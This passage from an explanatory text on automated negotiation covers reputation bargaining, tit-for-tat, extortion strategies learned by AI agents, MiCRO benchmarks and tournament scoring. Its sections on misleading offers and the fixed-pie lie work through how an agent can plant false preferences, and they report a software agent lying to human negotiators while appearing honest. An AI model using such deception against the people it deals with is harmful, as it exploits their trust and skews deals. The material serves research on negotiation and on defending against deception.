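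Suppose each side demands 0.8 of the pie, so that conceding yields 0.2. There is no deadline, but each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10%. If the opponent waits one more round instead of conceding, it loses about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If agent 1 concedes in that round, the opponent gets 0.8 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.6. The opponent is indifferent between waiting and conceding when agent 1 concedes at a rate λ1 that balances the two:

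λ1 = r2(1 − α1)/(α1 + α2 − 1) = 0.1 × 0.2/0.6 = 1/30 per round

Here α1 and α2 are the two demands, and r2 is the opponent's discount rate. Swapping the two sides in the formula gives the opponent's concession rate, λ2, which is also 1/30. If either side conceded faster than this, the other would strictly prefer to wait.

Suppose each side initially has a probability z = 0.05 of being obstinate. Only rational negotiators concede, so each round without a concession makes obstinacy more likely. After t such rounds, the probability is z · e^(λt), which is 14% after 30 rounds and 37% after 60. It reaches 100% after 90 rounds, by which time any rational negotiator has conceded.

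Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must reach this point at the same moment. If agent 1 reached it first, a rational opponent would know that waiting was pointless and concede at once. Agent 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand to benefit from the opponent's concession, so its rate of concession would no longer be constant.

A rational negotiator is indifferent between conceding immediately and fighting on, so it expects only 0.2 from the contest, and so does its opponent. Delay uses up most of the pie, even though the initial chance that either side was truly obstinate was only one in twenty.

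This example is exactly balanced, and a difference in patience changes the result considerably. Suppose the opponent loses only 5% per round to delay. Agent 1's concession rate falls to 1/60, so if both started on equal terms, agent 1 would need 180 rounds to convince the opponent that it was obstinate, twice as long as the opponent would need. To make up the difference, agent 1 has to concede at the start with probability 78%. If z were 0.01, that probability would be 90%.

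As z approaches zero, delay and inefficiency disappear. If the negotiators can also imitate a wide range of obstinate demands, their shares become inversely proportional to how much delay costs them. Here the opponent would get two-thirds of the pie and agent 1 one-third. Reputation can therefore determine the deal where best responding could not, but only because delay is costly and both sides agree on how likely each kind of obstinacy is.

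An opponent model can't distinguish an obstinate opponent from a rational imitator until the imitator concedes. Agent 1 therefore needs a realistic starting estimate of how common obstinate opponents are, and the offers will change this estimate slowly.

If delay costs nothing, as in most of the negotiations described so far, the concession rate in the formula is zero and neither side has a reason to give way before the deadline. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* analyses a related case in which a negotiator can threaten to leave unless the other side accepts its demand. The threat is credible because the negotiator might be obstinate. In the model, when one side can make this threat, the deal is unique and efficient, and the side that can influence the deadline gains bargaining power.

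People seem to imitate obstinate bargainers when doing so might benefit them. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory experiment that included obstinate types. Subjects copied those types' demands, broadly as the theory predicts.

### When both sides adapt

In the opposite case, both agents adapt. Each tries to estimate the other's target while its own offers lead the other to revise that target. Cross described human bargaining this way in *Negotiation as a Learning Process*. Each party plans around how it expects the other to behave, and changes both its expectations and its plan when the other behaves differently.

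Even if the two models are perfectly accurate, the result may depend on little more than where the agents start. In the pie negotiation, the best response to a target of β2 is 1 − β2. If agent 1 aims for 0.6 and the opponent for 0.4, each target is the best response to the other, so neither agent will move. The same is true of 0.9 and 0.1, or any other pair that adds to 1.

If the targets don't add up to 1, the agents may overshoot. Suppose both start at 0.7 and learn each other's target exactly. The best response to 0.7 is 0.3, so both drop to 0.3. The best response is then 0.7, so both go back up. If they revise their targets at the same time, they can repeat this until time runs out.

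A more cautious agent moves only part of the way towards its best response at each update. This usually stops the oscillation, but it rewards the agent that adapts less. Suppose both agents start at 0.7, and agent 1 moves 10% of the way each time while the opponent moves 30%. They have to give up 0.4 between them, and they do so in proportion to their speeds, so agent 1 ends at 0.6 and the opponent at 0.4. If agent 1 didn't adapt at all, it would keep 0.7.

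The designers of both agents have the same reason to slow them down, and if both stop adapting, they are back in the game between two hardheaded agents. (Speed is an advantage if both start too low, because the faster agent claims more of what is left over, but negotiating agents rarely begin by asking for too little.)

In practice, agents don't observe each other's targets. Each forecasts from its opponent's offers, which are partly a response to the agent's own earlier behaviour. An agent that stands firm while it gathers data may therefore lead its opponent to expect firmness. Two adaptive agents can still do well together, as the risk-neutral version of IAMhaggler2011 did against a copy of itself, but a balanced result is easier to reach when both agents have the same forecasting method and attitude to risk.

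### Answering concessions with concessions

Agent 1 can play tit-for-tat instead of trying to work out how little the opponent will accept. Tit-for-tat is best known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

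A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Axelrod attributed this kind of success to four qualities, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists as never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving and being easy to understand.

The last quality matters a lot in bargaining. Suppose agent 1 starts by demanding the whole pie and then concedes exactly as much as the opponent does. If the opponent stops at a demand of 0.8, agent 1 stops at 0.8 too, and they reach no deal. If the opponent comes down to 0.5, they agree. An opponent that understands agent 1's strategy should therefore aim for 0.5, but for 0.99 if it understands that agent 1 is purely adaptive.

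Adding tit-for-tat as a third strategy changes the earlier game. A tit-for-tat agent gets 0.5 against another tit-for-tat agent or an adaptive one, and nothing against a hardheaded one. If everybody plays tit-for-tat, a hardheaded agent earns nothing and has no reason to enter. But an adaptive agent earns 0.5, the same as everybody else, so adaptive agents can enter. Once they make up more than 62.5% of the population, a hardheaded agent earns more than 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and has a reason to enter too. Tit-for-tat agents protect the adaptive ones from hardheaded agents, but they get nothing from a hardheaded opponent, when adapting would earn them 0.2.

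Matching concessions is harder when agents negotiate over several issues than when they negotiate only over price. If agent 1 measures the opponent's concessions by its own utility, it may mistake some of them for retreats, as with the move from C to G. If it uses the opponent's utility, it has to estimate u2 after all. Two agents that each miss a concession by the other may also both stop conceding, much as one accidental defection in the prisoner's dilemma can set off a series of retaliations.

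Two strict tit-for-tat agents also have trouble starting, because each waits for the other to concede first. A designer can add small unprompted concessions, though an opponent may then learn to wait for those. MiCRO, which has no opponent model, answers each new offer from the opponent with a new offer of its own, so it doesn't need to measure concessions.

### From extortion to cooperation

Strategies other than tit-for-tat can also make an opponent's payoff depend on its behaviour. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use this dependence to extort an opponent that adapts. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a strategy that depends only on the previous round's moves can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

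Suppose each player gets 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extortioner can make its gain above 1 three times the other player's by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

If the other player always defects, both end up with 1. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. Cooperating is the other player's best response. The extortioner is making the hardheaded opponent's demand in another form, since the other player can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much.

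People don't always give that response. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners earned more than each of the people they faced but less than the generous players. Their human opponents refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and the extortioners' even more. In bargaining terms, these people had a minimum target and gave up earnings to hold to it.

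Learning agents can discover extortion for themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents that took into account how their opponents would learn from the game. They learned to extort simpler learners, but when two such agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This cooperation emerged only when they trained in a mixed group that included simple learners.

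In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents could reach the same result without any special method for modelling how an opponent learns. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game. Each learning agent was a sequence model, a network that chooses its next move based on the whole game so far.

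The agents played half their training games against another learning agent. In the other half they faced a randomly chosen fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to infer which kind of opponent they faced from its moves alone.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. In the second, which they introduced, the sequence model also predicts how the game will continue, and the agent shifts towards moves with higher predicted rewards. Across ten runs of each method, the agents converged to cooperation.

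The agents ended up defecting in two variants of the experiment. In one, they trained only against another learning agent, so they had no varied opponents to learn to recognise. In the other, Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game whom they were facing, so they didn't need to adapt during the game and an extortioner had no adaptation to exploit.

To find out why the mixed training worked, Weis and colleagues separated it into stages:

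1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It used the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms, and took the larger share of the reward.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training reinforced the change until both were cooperating.

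The second stage is the clearest experimental example of the weakness in the best-response argument. Without being programmed to exploit adaptation, the new agent learned by trial and error that an opponent that always gives its best response will accept a bad deal.

The third stage is more hopeful, but it carries over to negotiation less easily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players collect a payoff in every round, so an extortioner can reward or punish its opponent a hundred times per game. A single negotiation ends in one deal or none, so an agent that punishes its opponent by refusing the final offer can't benefit from what the opponent learns. Weekly negotiations between two companies' agents are closer to the experiment.

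Cooperation also settles less in a negotiation than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players who cooperate in every round get equal payoffs. Negotiators who stop blocking each other still have to choose between splits such as 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.2, both of which use up the whole pie.

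## Offers made to mislead the opponent's model

An opponent that stands firm can exploit agent 1's adaptation even if agent 1's model of it is accurate. Either side can also choose offers that make the other's model wrong. If the opponent estimates u1 from agent 1's offers, then an offer that it refuses still changes what it believes. Proposing ω is therefore worth

Pa(ω) · u1(ω) + (1 − Pa(ω)) · V(ω)

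to agent 1, where Pa(ω) is the chance that the opponent accepts, and V(ω) is what agent 1 expects from the rest of the negotiation once the opponent has seen ω and refused it. An agent that ignores the opponent's model treats V as the same for every offer. When the opponent is certain to refuse, only V matters, and agent 1 can propose whatever leaves the most useful impression.

An agent's offers may give the opponent a vague or false impression of its preferences. An agent that hides its preferences tries to reveal as little as possible, while one that sends false signals pretends to value an issue so that it can trade the issue away later.

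### Hiding

The simplest way for an agent to hide its preferences and limit is to repeat its opening offer until shortly before the deadline. A frequency model then can't be used to tell which issues matter more to the agent, and there are no concessions on which to base a forecast.

An agent can also choose at random among offers that are equally good for it. This disguises its concession schedule, as Shymanski intended with ChargingBoul, but it can reveal the agent's priorities. Suppose a client cares only about price, so it always asks for the same low price and picks fast, medium or slow delivery at random. Delivery then stays the same from one offer to the next only a third of the time, and a frequency model estimates weights of about 0.75 for price and 0.25 for delivery. Repeating a single offer would have hidden the client's priorities better, because neither issue would have changed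 and the model would have weighted them equally.

Hiding u1 has a drawback, because the opponent needs some idea of it to propose offers that suit agent 1. In the seven-offer example, an opponent that demands 0.50 and knows nothing about u1 may propose G as readily as C, even though C is better for agent 1.

### Pretending to care about delivery

Suppose a client and a supplier have to agree on a price and a delivery date, with three options for each. The client again cares only about price. The supplier cares equally about a high price and slow delivery. A halfway option scores 0.5 for either side.

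The supplier wants a fair deal, so it accepts an offer only if its own utility is at least as high as its estimate of the client's. It estimates the client's utility function with HardHeaded's frequency method. The table compares a straightforward client with one that tries to mislead the supplier's model.

| Time (t/T) | Straightforward client offers | Misleading client offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low price, fast delivery | Low price, fast delivery |
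| 0.2 | Low price, medium delivery | Medium price, fast delivery |
| 0.4 | Low price, slow delivery | Low price, fast delivery |
| 0.6 | Low price, slow delivery | Medium price, fast delivery |
| 0.8 | Medium price, slow delivery (accepted) | Low price, slow delivery (accepted) |
| Estimated weights for price and delivery | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |
| Estimated value of the deal to the client | 0.44 | 0.25 |
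| Real value to the client | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Value to the supplier | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The straightforward client gives up fast delivery first, since it loses nothing by doing so. The supplier twice refuses a low price with slow delivery, because it correctly estimates that this deal would give the client everything it wants. The client then has to concede on price.

The misleading client insists on fast delivery and moves the price back and forth. None of its first four offers is worth more than 0.25 to the supplier, so the supplier is unlikely to accept one. By the end, the supplier's model ranks the client's priorities in exactly the reverse order. When the client gives up fast delivery, the supplier mistakes this for a very large concession and agrees to a low price in return.

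Hiding its preferences would not have been enough for the client. If it had repeated its opening offer four times and then proposed a low price with slow delivery, the supplier would have estimated that deal's value to the client at 0.64 and refused it.

The lie works because the supplier uses its model to decide how much to concede. It can backfire against a time-based supplier, which uses its model only to choose among offers that already meet its demand. Once that demand has fallen to 0.50, the supplier can propose either a low price with slow delivery, worth 1.00 to the client, or a high price with fast delivery, worth nothing to the client. With a correct model it would propose the first, but the lie leads it to propose the second. The client can still get its favourite deal by proposing it, as it could have without lying.

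### The misrepresentation game

Researchers first worked out how best to lie about preferences in negotiations with people, who talk about what they want as well as making offers. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) defined the liar's problem as choosing the false preferences that earn the liar the most while the other side still believes the deal is fair and efficient.

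In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to the man. The woman values each apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives the woman two apples and the man everything else, so each gets $20. If the woman claims to like all fruit equally, the man thinks they are dividing a fixed pie worth $30. Three apples for the woman and three oranges for the man then looks like an even split at $15 each, but the woman really gets $30.

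The woman has copied the man's preferences, a tactic that Gratch and colleagues call the fixed-pie lie. A companion proof shows that it is the best possible lie if the liar knows the other side's ranking of the issues, preferences consist only of such rankings, and every issue has the same number of levels. Gratch and colleagues also calculated the results for all 14,400 pairs of rankings over five issues. Lying never earned less than honesty, and when the issues were divisible, it earned more unless the two sides really did want the same things.

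The advantage is less certain when the liar has to discover the other side's preferences first. In a simulation, each time the liar asked about the other side's preferences, it had to make a statement about its own. Lying did better than honesty after only a few questions and again once the liar knew the full ranking, but honesty sometimes did better in between. The liar can get stuck with an early lie. For example, it may claim to love apples it doesn't want, then learn that the other side doesn't want them either.

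The human experiment recruited 75 participants online. Each read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and decided whether to accept the other's offer. The offer was the same in all three versions.

| What the other negotiator revealed | Participants who accepted | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences, matching the participant's | 88% | 3.73 |
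| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

Participants who heard the truth could see that the other negotiator was taking the larger share. This is good evidence that beliefs about the other side affect what people accept. However, the participants judged only one offer in an imaginary negotiation and couldn't question it or make a counteroffer.

Later studies used real negotiations. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch examined a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and found that dishonest people won while seeming fair, much as the model predicts. In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017), a software agent told the lie to human opponents. The lie won the agent more points, and the agent still seemed honest. Agents made to push for more gained in the short term but left their opponents dissatisfied,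 which could hurt a company that expects to deal with the same people again.

Deception can strain a relationship even if nobody discovers it. *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?* reports that people who had deceived a counterpart felt guilty and were less likely to choose that counterpart again. A program doesn't feel this reluctance, but its owner may. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, found signs that people's willingness to endorse deceptive tactics can change after they gain experience negotiating.

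### The 2026 league

The Automated Negotiation League's challenge for 2026 was deception between agents. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent knew its own utility function and reservation value but not its opponent's, and the two exchanged offers over several issues for a fixed number of rounds. As in 2024, agents couldn't store anything between negotiations.

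An agent's score had two parts. The first was its advantage, the utility it gained over its reservation value as a share of the most it could have gained. The second was a share of one extra point, which the two agents divided according to the accuracy of their opponent models. For agents A and B, with deal o, A's score was

(uA(o) − rA)/(max uA − rA) + τA/(τA + τB)

where rA is A's reservation value and τA is the accuracy of A's model of B.

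The league measured accuracy with Kendall's rank correlation (τ), which checks whether the model ranks pairs of possible offers in the same order as the real utility function. If there are no ties, the rescaled τ is the fraction of pairs that the model orders correctly. An agent without a model got no share of the point.

| Accuracy of A's model | Accuracy of B's model | A's share of the point |
|---|---|---|
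| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

If A hides its preferences so well that B can only guess, B's accuracy falls to about 0.50. To push it lower, A has to send false signals that make B rank offers backwards. A can increase its share, and therefore its score, either by deceiving B or by modelling B more accurately.

Entrants had reason to expect opponents they could mislead by repeating a demand, because two of the three example agents in ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* (2026) use a frequency model. The third assumes that its opponent's preferences are the opposite of its own. It learns nothing from offers, so they cannot mislead it.

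The organisers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The closing leaderboard, which is separate from the final standings, comes from a run of 25,600 negotiations between 40 agents. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* gives the spread of each agent's scores, including these:

| Agent | Leaderboard rank | Mean score | Lower quartile | Median |
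|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangAgent | 1 | 5,154 | 2,620 | 5,478 |
| AgentNexus_2.0 | 2 | 5,092 | 2,988 | 5,285 |
| Snake | 3 | 5,020 | 2,591 | 5,000 |
| DecepTor | 21 | 4,260 | 2,499 | 2,670 |
| Default Agent | 40 | 1,245 | 0 | 488 |

The same three agents led each of the last five runs, but in varying order, so the differences between them mean little. Snake broke a naming rule and was not among the 32 agents listed for the official competition.

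The leaderboard doesn't report advantage and deception separately or describe the agents' strategies, but its scores look like the average of the two multiplied by 10,000. On that scale, an agent that reaches no deal and gets half of the extra point scores 2,500, and many agents have a lower quartile very close to this. The default agent never scored above 5,000, the most that an agent can get without any share of the extra point.

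If this reading is right, DecepTor gained little or nothing from the deal in about half of its negotiations, while the leaders usually did much better. The leaders may have ranked highly more because they made good deals than because they misled their opponents. The scoring would reward good deals more, since two agents that deceive each other equally well get only half a point each and may also miss a deal that would have helped both.

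### Defending the model

Researchers have tested misleading offers much more than the defences against them. The league comes closest to testing those defences between programs, because every agent's model faced an opponent with a reason to mislead it, but total scores don't show which models resisted being misled.

One defence is for a negotiator to give less weight to demands that it is certain to refuse. The opponent risks nothing by making them, so they are weak evidence of what it wants. HardHeaded's method does the opposite, giving the most weight to repetitions early in the negotiation, when refusal is most likely. Giving more weight to later repetitions wouldn't have protected the supplier, because the client kept up its pretence until its final offer. If the supplier had ignored every offer that it was bound to refuse, it would have had almost no evidence left, and with an honest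 client it would have thrown away useful information.

A minimum target limits the supplier's loss even if it doesn't detect the lie. If the supplier never accepts less than 0.60, it refuses a low price with slow delivery, whatever its model of the client. The misleading client then has to offer a medium price, as the straightforward one did. But the minimum target prevents a deal if the client has another supplier and a reservation value of 0.60, because a medium price is then worth less to the client than no deal. A low price might still have left the supplier better off than no deal.

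The supplier can also test its model by making an offer that the model predicts the client will like. In the example, it could propose a high price with fast delivery. This is worth 0.50 to the supplier, the same as the deal it was tricked into, and its predicted value to the client is 1.00. A client that cared only about delivery should accept, but the misleading client has to either refuse or accept a deal worth nothing to it.

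Gratch and colleagues proposed this test for the fruit negotiation but didn't try it. The man would offer to take the apples and leave the oranges, a swap that shouldn't matter to someone who likes all fruit equally. They also suggested comparing what people say with what they offer. Nazari and Gratch found that deceptive negotiators showed signals that a program might use to detect them. However, those signals came from people talking face to face, and a program that exchanges only offers reveals far less.

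An honest client may also refuse the test offer to hold out for a lower price, so a refusal isn't proof of a lie. Suppose the supplier thinks the client is equally likely to be honest or lying, and that an honest client would accept the test offer 70% of the time and a liar 5% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 76%. Early in the negotiation, when even an honest client refuses almost everything, the supplier would learn very little from a refusal. The test works best near the deadline, but the supplier then has the least time left to correct its model and find another deal.

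## What opponent modelling gains in tournaments

An opponent model takes work to build and an opponent can mislead it, so a designer needs to know how much it adds to an agent's score. A tournament ranking can't show this, because entrants also differ in how they bid and accept offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian dealer, for example, did better than their Trade-off dealer, but the two also searched for offers differently.

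In their 2016 survey, Baarslag and colleagues wrote that opponent models help agents find better deals for both sides, avoid failed negotiations and protect themselves from exploitation. They also complained that researchers had tested models on different benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare.

A cleaner test replaces one model with another, or with none, and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues compared models that learn during a negotiation in an early study, *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation* (2012). They wanted to know when such models help an agent that negotiates in real time, where updating the model leaves less time for making offers.

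### A perfect model against none

The seven-offer example shows how such a swap can affect the result. Suppose agent 1 insists on at least 0.80, so it can propose A, B or C. The opponent will accept C from round 90 onwards, but never proposes C itself because it has a poor model of u1. With a perfect model of u2, agent 1 proposes C and gets 0.80. Without a model, it picks one of the three at random each time, and its result depends on how many proposals it can still make once the opponent will accept C.

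| Proposals left | Chance of proposing C at least once | Expected utility without a model | Gain from a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Agent 1 can make eleven proposals in rounds 90 to 100, so a perfect model of its opponent helps it almost not at all here. Programs can often make up for knowing little about the opponent by trying many offers. A model helps more if the agent has time for only a few proposals, or if there are thousands of offers that it would accept and the opponent would reject.

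A bad opponent model can be worse than none. For example, if agent 1 wrongly believes that the opponent likes A best of the three, it proposes A every time and ends up with 0.30.

When agents negotiate only over price, a model of the opponent's preferences adds nothing, because agent 1 already knows that the opponent wants the opposite. An estimate of the opponent's limit can still help. In the first negotiation over the seven offers, agent 1 settled for D too early even though it knew u2.

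### MiCRO: one new offer for another

De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*, examined how well an agent could do without an opponent model. Before the negotiation, an agent using MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) ranks all possible offers from best to worst for itself. It then counts the different offers it has made (m) and the different offers it has received (n).

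- If m is no greater than n, the agent proposes the next offer on its list.
- If m is greater than n, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
- It never proposes an offer worth less than its reservation value, and repeats an earlier one instead.
- It accepts any offer that is at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to propose.

In the seven-offer example, agent 1's list is A, B, C, D, G, E, F, and the opponent's is F, E, D, C, G, B, A. If both play MiCRO and agent 1 starts, the negotiation goes as follows:

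| Agent 1 proposes | Least the opponent will accept | Opponent proposes | Least agent 1 will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | F | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | E | 0.80 |
| C | 0.75 | D | 0.65 |

Agent 1 accepts D after each side has made three offers. If the opponent had started, it would have reached the fourth place on its list first and accepted C. Starting therefore lowers agent 1's utility by 0.15, although one step matters much less when there are thousands of possible offers.

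MiCRO resembles tit-for-tat, but it ignores the size of the opponent's concessions. It counts any new offer as a concession, even one that is worse for the recipient than the last, as when agent 1 is offered G after C. The agent needs only a ranking of the offers, not numerical utilities.

### Results against competition agents

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the leading agents from four past competitions. Each negotiation lasted up to 180 seconds, and every pair of agents met at least three times in each domain (a set of issues and preferences). The averages below are given with and without self-play, in which an agent negotiates with a copy of itself.

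| Rivals | Domains | MiCRO, with self-play | Best rival | MiCRO, without self-play | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 (AgentLG) | 0.663 | 0.66 (AgentLG) |
| Top 3 of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 (MetaAgent) | 0.66 | 0.64 (MetaAgent) |
| Top 3 of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 (Beta One) | 0.641 | 0.636 (Beta One) |
| Top 3 of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 (AgentGG) | 0.75 | 0.75 (AgentGG) |

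The 2012 group included CUHKAgent and OMAC, both of which model their opponents. MiCRO outscored CUHKAgent by 0.611 to 0.508 and OMAC by 0.629 to 0.591 in their negotiations. The 2012 and 2013 comparisons are the fairest, because competitors designed their 2018 agents for three-party negotiations and their 2019 agents for negotiations in which each agent knew only part of its own preferences.

MiCRO's lead is small in most of these tests and nearly disappears without self-play. But the other agents, built on years of research on forecasting and preference learning, did no better than an agent that only counts offers.

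The results show that an agent can reach the same level in these domains without a model. They don't prove that the other agents' models were useless. CUHKAgent might have scored much lower without its model, and only a swap test could show that. De Jonge concluded that researchers may need to reassess models tested only in these domains.

MiCRO also avoids the computing time that a model requires. In the largest domain, with 390,625 possible offers, two MiCRO agents always agreed within 80 seconds, even though each conceded by the smallest possible step.

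### Why the usual domains suit MiCRO

When two MiCRO agents negotiate, each becomes willing to accept more offers, moving down its list one place at a time. They can agree once there is an offer both would accept. In the seven-offer example, this happens at the fourth place, when agent 1 would accept A, B, C or D and the opponent would accept F, E, D or C. Both would accept C or D, so agent 1 gets at least 0.65 and the opponent at least 0.55. De Jonge calls these minimums the balance values.

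The balance values are useful targets only if they lie near a good deal. In 35 domains from the 2012 and 2013 competitions, De Jonge compared them with the Nash deal, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In 29 of the domains, each side's balance value was within 0.1 of what that side would get from the Nash deal, and in 20 it was within 0.05.

This closeness is related to symmetry between the two sides' rankings. If a Pareto-optimal offer has the same place on both lists, its utilities are exactly the balance values. In the example, the Nash deal, D, is fourth on agent 1's list and third on the opponent's. De Jonge saw no obvious reason why so many competition domains come close to this condition.

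The example loses its symmetry if F comes in five versions that differ only in a detail neither side cares about. The opponent can then make five new offers without giving anything up, while agent 1 answers with A, B, C, D and G. If both play MiCRO, they agree on E, which gives agent 1 0.45 and the opponent 0.90. If F comes in ten versions, agent 1 runs out of offers above its reservation value before the opponent has conceded anything, and they reach no deal.

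An agent with a model of u2 would recognise that the five versions were worth the same to the opponent, and could refuse to treat them as concessions. Competition domains in which both sides have similar numbers of good offers don't test this ability, so results from them may understate a model's value in other domains.

De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to automated negotiation, and intended MiCRO for testing other strategies, not for practical use or for bargaining with people. De Jonge recommended that researchers move to harder problems, such as the non-linear domains of the 2014 competition or the board game Diplomacy, or at least include MiCRO in their comparisons.

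### Opponents that MiCRO handles badly

MiCRO does worse than a best response against an opponent that follows a fixed schedule. In the seven-offer example, agent 1 has already proposed A, B and C when the time-based opponent offers D. D is next on agent 1's list, so agent 1 accepts it instead of waiting for the opponent to offer C.

The result is worse if the opponent stops conceding. Suppose it proposes F and then E, and will accept nothing else. Agent 1 proposes A, B and C, then makes no new offers because it has made three different offers and received only two. Both sides get 0.30. An adaptive agent would have accepted E and got 0.45.

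MiCRO's refusal has the benefit of discouraging opponents from stopping early. An opponent that stops at E gets 0.90 against a purely adaptive agent but only 0.30 against MiCRO. If it expects MiCRO, it should continue to D, which is worth 0.75 to it. A designer who expects to meet many MiCRO agents therefore has little reason to enter an agent that stops early.

This failure may have occurred in the 2019 comparison, where MiCRO averaged only 0.48 against an agent named KakeSoba, while AgentGG got 0.54. KakeSoba averaged just 0.44 against itself, as one would expect from an agent that often refuses to concede.

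An opponent can also trick MiCRO by making offers it does not intend to honour. De Jonge proved that MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value against a consistent opponent. Among other things, a consistent agent never refuses an offer at least as good for it as one it has already proposed. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, de Jonge's later paper *Theoretical properties of the MiCRO negotiation strategy* proves that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that usually hold in the competition.

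Without consistency, the guarantee fails. Suppose the opponent knows agent 1's ranking and answers each proposal with an offer just below what agent 1 will accept:

| Agent 1 (MiCRO) proposes | Opponent replies with | Value to agent 1 | Least agent 1 will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | D | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| C | G | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D | F | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| G | E | 0.45 | 0.45 |

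Agent 1 accepts E, and the opponent gets 0.90 instead of the 0.75 it would have got from D. To do this, the opponent refused C and D after proposing both itself, which the protocol allows. It needs a good model of agent 1's preferences, because agent 1 would accept an offer made one turn too late. MiCRO doesn't use an opponent model, but its opponents may still benefit from having one.

### The same scores, several winners

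A tournament average gives every opponent equal weight, so it depends on who enters. De Jonge's comparison with the 2018 agents shows how much the choice of opponents can affect the average. Each row in the table gives one agent's average utility against the opponents named at the top.

| Agent | MiCRO | Beta One | AgreeableAgent2018 | Meng Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.745 | 0.685 | 0.583 | 0.65 |
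| Beta One | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.532 | 0.69 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Meng Wan | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

MiCRO has the best average over all four opponents, but the ranking can change with the number of teams that enter each agent. Suppose three teams enter Beta One, one enters MiCRO, and no agent plays against itself. Each Beta One agent then averages 0.701, because it meets two others of its kind, while MiCRO averages 0.685. With three MiCRO agents and one Beta One, MiCRO averages 0.725 and Beta One averages 0.686.

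Self-play can change a ranking too, because some agents can't reach a deal with copies of themselves. In the 2013 comparison, TheFawkes averaged 0.59 against the other agents but only 0.395 against itself. It was level with TMFAgent when self-play was excluded, but including self-play dropped it to last place, at 0.54 to TMFAgent's 0.59. Some of its low self-play score may come from late agreements rather than failed negotiations, because delay reduced the value of a deal in some domains.

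In the 2019 comparison, KakeSoba averaged 0.44 against itself, while MiCRO averaged 0.753 against itself in the same domains. Delay doesn't explain KakeSoba's score, because de Jonge removed discounting. De Jonge also set all reservation values to zero, so a failed negotiation scored zero. If KakeSoba's deals with itself were as good on average as MiCRO's, about 40% of its negotiations with itself must have failed.

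Self-play counts for a quarter of an agent's average score in a tournament with four agents, but only a fortieth in one with 40. A hardheaded agent can therefore do well in a large tournament even if it never reaches a deal with its own copy. This weakness becomes serious if the agent wins and many companies adopt it, because its copies will then often negotiate with each other.

### What happens when entrants can switch

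Empirical game-theoretic analysis treats the table of average scores as a game in which each designer chooses one of the listed agents. A designer switches if another agent would score higher against the agents the other designers are using. If nobody has a reason to switch, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. The method is called empirical because the payoffs come from actual negotiations between the agents.

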